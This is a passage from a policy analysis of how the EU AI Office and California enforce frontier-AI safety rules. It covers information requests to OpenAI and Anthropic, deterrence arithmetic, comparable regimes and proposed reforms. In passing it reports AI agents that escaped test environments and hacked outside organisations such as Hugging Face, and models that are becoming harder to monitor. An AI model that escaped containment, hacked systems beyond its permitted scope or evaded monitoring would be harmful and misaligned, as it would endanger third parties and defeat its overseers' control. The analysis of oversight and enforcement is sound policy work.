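The Commission at first refused to name any recipient of the safety questions. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, along with several unnamed Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission hasn't confirmed any others by name, though it's reasonable to guess that other leading developers also received the questions.

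Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the Office had sent the requests because it found the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient.

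This was probably not a new round of requests. In a speech in Dublin on the day of the report, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in August. The word "investigating" also overstates what the Commission had done, at least in the legal sense. Almost four weeks later, Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the first steps are always requests for information and that the Commission *could* also open investigations.

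### The November questions

All the companies sent the safety questions had replied by 9 November, and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She didn't say whether the companies with missing training-data summaries had replied.

On 6 November, the Office sent more questions, only to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had corrected their practices. A Commission spokesperson said the last question covers changes to risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

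The question about changed practices is the closest the AI Office is publicly known to have come to asking about a framework revision. Both companies have signed the Code, under which a serious incident can oblige them to reassess their frameworks before the yearly deadline. If a framework assumed that a test environment would contain a model, and the model got out, the company has an obvious reason to re-examine that assumption. A complete answer would say whether it did and what it changed. But a company could answer truthfully by listing new firewalls and monitoring software, without mentioning its framework.

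Virkkunen said that companies had sent the Office incident reports, but that its information was still incomplete and it had learned of some cases from the press. This doesn't prove that either company broke its duty to report. A journalist may have published the story before the company reported the incident, or the company may have judged that the incident wasn't serious enough to report. The company may also not have known about the incident. OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim, and Virkkunen acknowledged that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing.

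Asking a company how many incidents it has had therefore helps show whether it can detect them. If it can't count its escapes, it has a monitoring problem that may be more worrying than any single incident. A higher number isn't necessarily worse, since a company that looks harder will find more.

Press accounts don't make clear whether the November questions were a new formal request under Article 91 or an informal follow-up to the first one. If they were a formal request, the Commission could fine a company for refusing to answer or replying only in part.

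### Whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing

To penalize anyone over these incidents, the AI Office must first show that the AI Act covers them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

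An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act while a model is being tested, but the Act becomes enforceable if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act contains one. Scannell's reading of the text seems better for an unreleased model, because a developer who loses control of a product hasn't supplied it to anyone.

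The Commission has a much stronger case if the escaped model was already on the EU market. The exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches that market, and Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its use. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that its own experiments with a released model are outside the Commission's authority. The July attack involved two OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, so the strength of the Commission's case could differ between them.

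OpenAI could also object that the Commission had no power to impose fines in July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission might avoid this objection by focusing on safeguards that were still inadequate once it had that power, or on a false answer to one of its requests.

Many of the promises companies make in their frameworks are about unreleased models, including when to test them and how to contain them. If Scannell is right, the AI Office may be able to read these promises but not penalize a company for breaking them, unless the company later puts the model on the market.

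The Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Bot Mutiny wrote that the experts were concerned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. They also warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. The reports of the meeting don't mention a qualified alert.

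### The number of proceedings and fines

As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known formal proceedings or fines against model providers under the AI Act.

| Step | Publicly known use against model providers |
|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogues | Since 2025, with providers the Commission hasn't named |
| Requests for information | Sent in August 2026, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
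| Evaluation of a model by the Commission | None |
| Corrective measures or market restrictions | None |
| Formal proceedings | None |
| Fines | None |

Some of these zeros are less certain than others. A fine on a large developer would be very hard to keep secret, but the AI Office could be preparing an evaluation, or using a dialogue to agree on changes to a framework, without outsiders knowing.

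The Commission has also acted against technology companies under laws other than the AI Act, and these actions are easy to mistake for AI Act enforcement. On 2 December, it used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. A new AI Act ban on such systems took effect the same day, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. The €890 million fine on Google that the Commission announced in the summer was for breaching the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

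### Dialogue first or early penalties

The AI Office treats its formal powers as a fallback for when dialogue fails, and a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" just before the powers began, according to Soares. The requests mostly fit this approach. The companies that had to explain their missing training-data summaries had stayed out of the dialogues, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions because their voluntary documents were insufficient. On this view, one would expect four months without a fine if companies are answering and the Office is still reading their answers.

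In July, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted to make the point before the first decisions rather than criticise them afterwards.

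Touzet's prediction is plausible. A company's lawyers will watch what happens to the first provider that gives a poor answer, and if nothing happens, they will advise their client that a poor answer carries little risk. But an early fine could also backfire. If the Commission rushed a case about an escape during testing and the Court of Justice decided that the Act didn't apply, every developer would learn that the Act didn't cover its testing.

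The Commission could not realistically have imposed a fine within three months, given the steps it has to complete first. The opening of formal proceedings would be a fairer test of whether the Office is willing to use its powers, and Touzet's six months don't end until February 2027.

The Office has done better on Touzet's advice about whom to watch. She wanted it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The August questions about security, evaluators and monitoring went to such companies and covered more than the summer's hacks. The November questions were more reactive, since they followed incidents that had been in the news for months. As publicly described, neither round included questions specifically about biological weapons, one of the risks Touzet warned against neglecting just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

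In November, The Future Society and two other groups wrote to EU leaders with more specific demands, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its requests with its other powers, including evaluating models, removing them from the market and imposing fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report, such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

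For safety frameworks, the demand for verification may be more urgent than the demand for fines. In November, the AI Office was analysing replies from the companies it was checking, and the frameworks and Model Reports it could compare them with came from the same companies.

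## Whether enforcement is strong enough to change what developers do

A company that cares only about money will break its safety framework if it expects to gain more than it loses. A simple model of deterrence puts the condition like this:

*G* > *p* × *F* + *C*

*G* is the gain from the violation, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *C* is every other cost, such as lawyers' fees, lost customers and court orders.

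For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, five maximum penalties under SB 53 would total $5 million, or 0.025 percent of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be $600 million, or 120 times as much.

But a penalty is far from certain, because the regulator has to notice the violation, decide to act and prove its case. If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of a penalty is 12.5 percent.

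| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of five SB 53 penalties | Expected cost of the maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | $600 million |
| 12.5% | $625,000 | $75 million |
| 1% | $50,000 | $6 million |

Suppose the company's new model would add 5 percent to its revenue, and the company could release it a month early by skipping a safeguard that its framework requires. The extra month would bring in about $83 million. Five SB 53 penalties wouldn't outweigh that even if they were certain. The maximum EU fine would, but only if the chance of a penalty was above about 14 percent. (Counting profit instead of revenue would lower that figure.)

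The Commission may also fine developers far less than the maximum. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, but Google's July 2026 fine was only 0.22 percent of its annual revenue, according to an EU official cited in The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. At that rate, the $20 billion company would pay $44 million, about half of what it made from the early release.

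### The case that the penalties are too weak

California designed SB 53 to be mild. A State Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach". The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had harsher penalties, and the expert group he then appointed focused more on transparency than on punishing companies, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

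Those three companies still lobbied against SB 53. They said they wanted uniform federal rules, and a lobbyist for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was most worried that other states would follow California. Neither objection has much to do with a $1 million penalty, so the lobbying is weak evidence that the companies expected the law to hurt them. Senator Wiener, however, said in February 2026 that opposition shows a law is "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

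A company may also risk more by complying with a disclosure law than by breaking it. Shen, Liu and colleagues make this argument in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) about a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books could face an expensive copyright suit, so it may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law and risk a small penalty.

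The same reasoning could apply to safety frameworks. If a developer admits in its transparency report that it skipped a promised test, it gives evidence to Bonta and to anyone the model later harms. Omitting this risks a second penalty of at most $1 million, and only if somebody finds out.

In California, though, the company could have earned most of the $83 million lawfully by rewriting its framework first. The gain from breaking SB 53 is that it keeps the change secret and avoids criticism from journalists, customers and its own staff. A $1 million penalty might outweigh that gain. SB 53's penalties may therefore be large enough to deter a company from hiding that it has weakened its framework, but they give it little reason to keep the stronger one.

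Fines are less likely to deter the early release in the EU, because rewriting the framework wouldn't make it lawful under Article 55. The expected fine therefore has to exceed the full $83 million.

### What a violation can cost besides the fine

Most replies to this argument concern *C*, the other costs. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of the AI Act's enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. He based his forecast on the early years of two other EU laws, one on data protection and one on cybersecurity.

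If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns a quarter of it in the EU and has to withdraw its products there for two months, it loses about $833 million, more than the maximum fine. But a withdrawal would also hurt every European business that had built on the company's models. The Commission would need a very good reason to order one, and a company that had only sent a document late could safely ignore the threat.

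Court orders could matter in California too. Suppose a judge ordered the company to build more secure test environments, and this delayed each new model by two weeks. Under the earlier assumption about what a new model earns, each delay would cost about $38 million, over seven times the five SB 53 penalties combined. Bonta is asking for an order of this general kind in his suit against OpenAI.

An investigation can also harm a developer even if it ends without a penalty. It takes up senior staff's time and can reveal things the company would have preferred to keep private, such as the 80 losses of control cited in the complaint against OpenAI. If a court found that a developer had lied about its safeguards, the finding would help other plaintiffs, and business customers might use it to renegotiate their contracts or leave. A settlement without a finding would be much less useful to them.

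How customers and investors would react to a court ruling that a developer lied about safety is mostly guesswork, because neither law has yet led to one. Shen and colleagues cite research that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful, so few customers are likely to notice that a framework has changed. They would find a court ruling much easier to understand than a changelog.

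### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful comparison because, like SB 53, it relies heavily on companies to publish information about themselves. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year. Employers must publish the results and notify job applicants.

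To test whether employers did this, 155 student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the first six months.

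The study didn't show that the other employers broke the law. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to explain the decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is outside its scope, or has no such tool. The study calls this "null compliance".

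Nearly all the published audits reported a result above 0.8 on the usual measure of bias, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. US regulators may suspect discrimination when the result is below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a good reason not to publish them. On the study's reading of the daily penalty, breaking the law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost much more.

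The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe what the auditors did:

- They phoned the city's helpline with test complaints. Most of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, and the city told one caller to complain to the employer she was accusing.
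- They re-examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found 17 potential violations. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says the city had found only one.
- They checked whether the city looked for violations without waiting for complaints. It had the power to do so but rarely did, and it had never investigated why it received so few complaints.

All 32 companies had at least tried to comply by publishing an audit, so the count of 17 potential violations leaves out employers that published nothing.

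The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study the low number of complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, so it may continue to see little evidence of violations.

Company discretion is the part of this that applies best to SB 53. A developer decides for itself whether a change to its framework is material and whether an incident is critical. If it gives no notice of a material modification for a year, it may have changed nothing important or decided that its changes weren't material.

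The low publication rate in New York City is a weaker guide to what will happen under SB 53. The city has a huge number of employers, many of which may never have heard of the law, while SB 53's framework duties cover only a few large developers, which have their own lawyers and are monitored by several watchdogs. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has published a framework. Bonta can also issue subpoenas, though New York's example suggests he may not use that power.

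### Food labels

Food labels are a better test of whether companies tell the truth once they publish. Shen and colleagues report that 48 percent of the products that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled at random in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped sampling at random, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

A developer's claim that its experts considered a risk and found it acceptable is much harder to check than a vitamin claim, which a regulator can test in a laboratory. But food regulators have hundreds of thousands of claims to check, while the AI Office has the frameworks and reports of a few dozen companies, so it could read them all and test a sample of their claims.

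### The first fine under the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the closest guide to how quickly it might fine an AI developer. The act's strictest duties apply to very large platforms, and the Commission designated X, formerly Twitter, as one in April 2023, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025). The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, on 5 December 2025, in its first fine under the act.

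The fine covered only a misleading "blue checkmark", an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The broader investigation into illegal content and manipulation was still open. X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark, and 90 to submit a plan for the other two problems.

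If the Commission opened proceedings against an AI developer in January 2027 and took equally long, it would impose the fine in January 2029. By then, the developer might have replaced the model several times, and the managers who released it might have moved on. A fine that late may still cost the company money, but it does less to discourage the people who decide on releases.

An AI Act case could well take longer, because outsiders can't see a developer's internal test records, whereas anyone could look at X's checkmark and test its advertising archive. The first case under any law also tends to be slow, since officials have no precedent to follow and expect the company to challenge every step. But a case about an unanswered request for information should be much faster.

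A company can also end an investigation early by cooperating. The Commission announced on the day it fined X that TikTok had made legally binding commitments to improve its advertising transparency (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025, *X fined €120m for breach of EU’s Digital Services Act*). The AI Act allows similar commitments, so the first visible result of an AI Act case could easily be a commitment rather than a fine.

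### Staff and expertise

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. If they pursued every company with a missing training-data summary, each would have roughly one company to handle, in addition to any work on safety frameworks.

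The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, though these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. That would be a large increase, but the Office would still have to find people who can judge whether a frontier model was tested well, and the companies it supervises compete for the same people.

The California Department of Justice doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for its AI work. Shen and colleagues say that California's government has little expertise in AI. Unless the department hires outside specialists, the suit against OpenAI will probably take up much of the expertise it has. A second large case, perhaps against a developer whose framework violation has hurt nobody, would have to compete with that suit for staff.

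Shen and colleagues suggest that a disclosure law needs one clearly responsible agency, enough resources for that agency, and penalties proportionate to the violation. SB 53 makes the Attorney General clearly responsible for enforcement, although the Attorney General depends on OES for some of the evidence. Its penalties are poorly matched to violations because they are capped at $1 million. The AI Act has a clear enforcer and large fines, so its weakest point is likely to be staffing.

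### American trade threats

Most of the best-known companies the Commission might fine under the AI Act are American, and President Donald Trump has threatened to retaliate against EU fines on American technology companies. The day after the Commission fined Google in July 2026, he announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the US impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unfair. He predicted a "substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties "will be entirely reversed", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices, claiming unfair fines*.

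Trump has carried out some of his threats against the EU and retreated from others. Mason reported in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, although Trump could revive an old one into European taxes on digital services.

If the Commission fined an American developer $50 million and the US responded with tariffs, European carmakers and other exporters that have nothing to do with AI could easily lose far more than $50 million. The Commission therefore has a reason to hesitate even if its case is strong. A company that knows this may estimate a lower *p*.

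So far, the threat hasn't stopped the AI Office from questioning American developers. But answering questions is a small burden for the companies, and a large fine or an order to withdraw a model would test the Commission's resolve much better. Trade pressure may also make binding commitments more attractive to the Commission, since they change a company's behaviour without the publicity of a fine.

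### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress could also override, or "preempt", SB 53 by passing a federal law. As of early December 2026, it had not done so, and SB 53 remained in force.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a US Department of Justice task force to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules already preempt some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. By late November, neither the order nor the proposed statement had led to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's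 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

However, a legal challenge can lead a state to weaken its law even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, before any court had decided the case. California seems less likely to weaken its law, since its governor and governor-elect both want a stronger one.

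In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". States could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws against developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Such a law might end SB 53 but leave Bonta free to bring more suits like the one against OpenAI.

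Congress has rejected broad preemption of state AI laws before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

The third attempt was a draft published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have weakened the states but strengthened enforcement, at least until it expired. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models and replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal one. Developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records and staff, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million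 per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For the $20 billion company, five violations that each lasted 30 days could have cost $150 million, compared with $5 million under SB 53.

Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Act might leave the current SB 53 in place, since it bars only "new" obligations, but it would block much of what California wants to add.

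That bill's prospects changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Trahan is now rewriting it to preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to this, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under this version, California could keep SB 53 wherever it was stricter, but somebody would have to decide which law is stricter when one has higher penalties and the other requires more disclosure.

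State officials and companies still disagree about preemption. At a panel on 1 December, the head of a technology industry association argued that companies need one standard for all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposed a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

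### Proposals to close the gaps

The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would fix several weaknesses in SB 53. The state would set baseline safety standards, instead of each company setting its own. This would close the largest gap in the law, which is that a developer can escape a duty by rewriting its own framework.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several changes that would make violations easier to find:

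- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- State officials might assign auditors to companies, so that companies couldn't choose their own.

The last idea responds to a problem that Rif Saurous of METR described at a California Senate hearing, which is that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they get more work. Auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would give California some of the access that the AI Office already has for signatories of the Code.

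The most drastic proposal would let state officials shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, and the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once it had passed. Such an order could cost a developer far more than $1 million, but it is meant for emergencies and would not apply when a developer merely failed to publish a justification.

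Neither the governor's announcement nor the CalMatters list includes higher penalties. In the deterrence model, the recommendations raise *p* and *C* but leave *F* unchanged. Even if better audits made a penalty certain, five maximum penalties would cost the $20 billion company only $5 million. The mandatory standards would therefore need to carry some other consequence, such as a ban on releasing a model until an auditor has approved it.

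From 7 December, state legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic welcomed the report's focus on independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Five violations could cost a developer up to $13 million, compared with up to $5 million in California. For the company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $13 million is 0.065 percent of that revenue.
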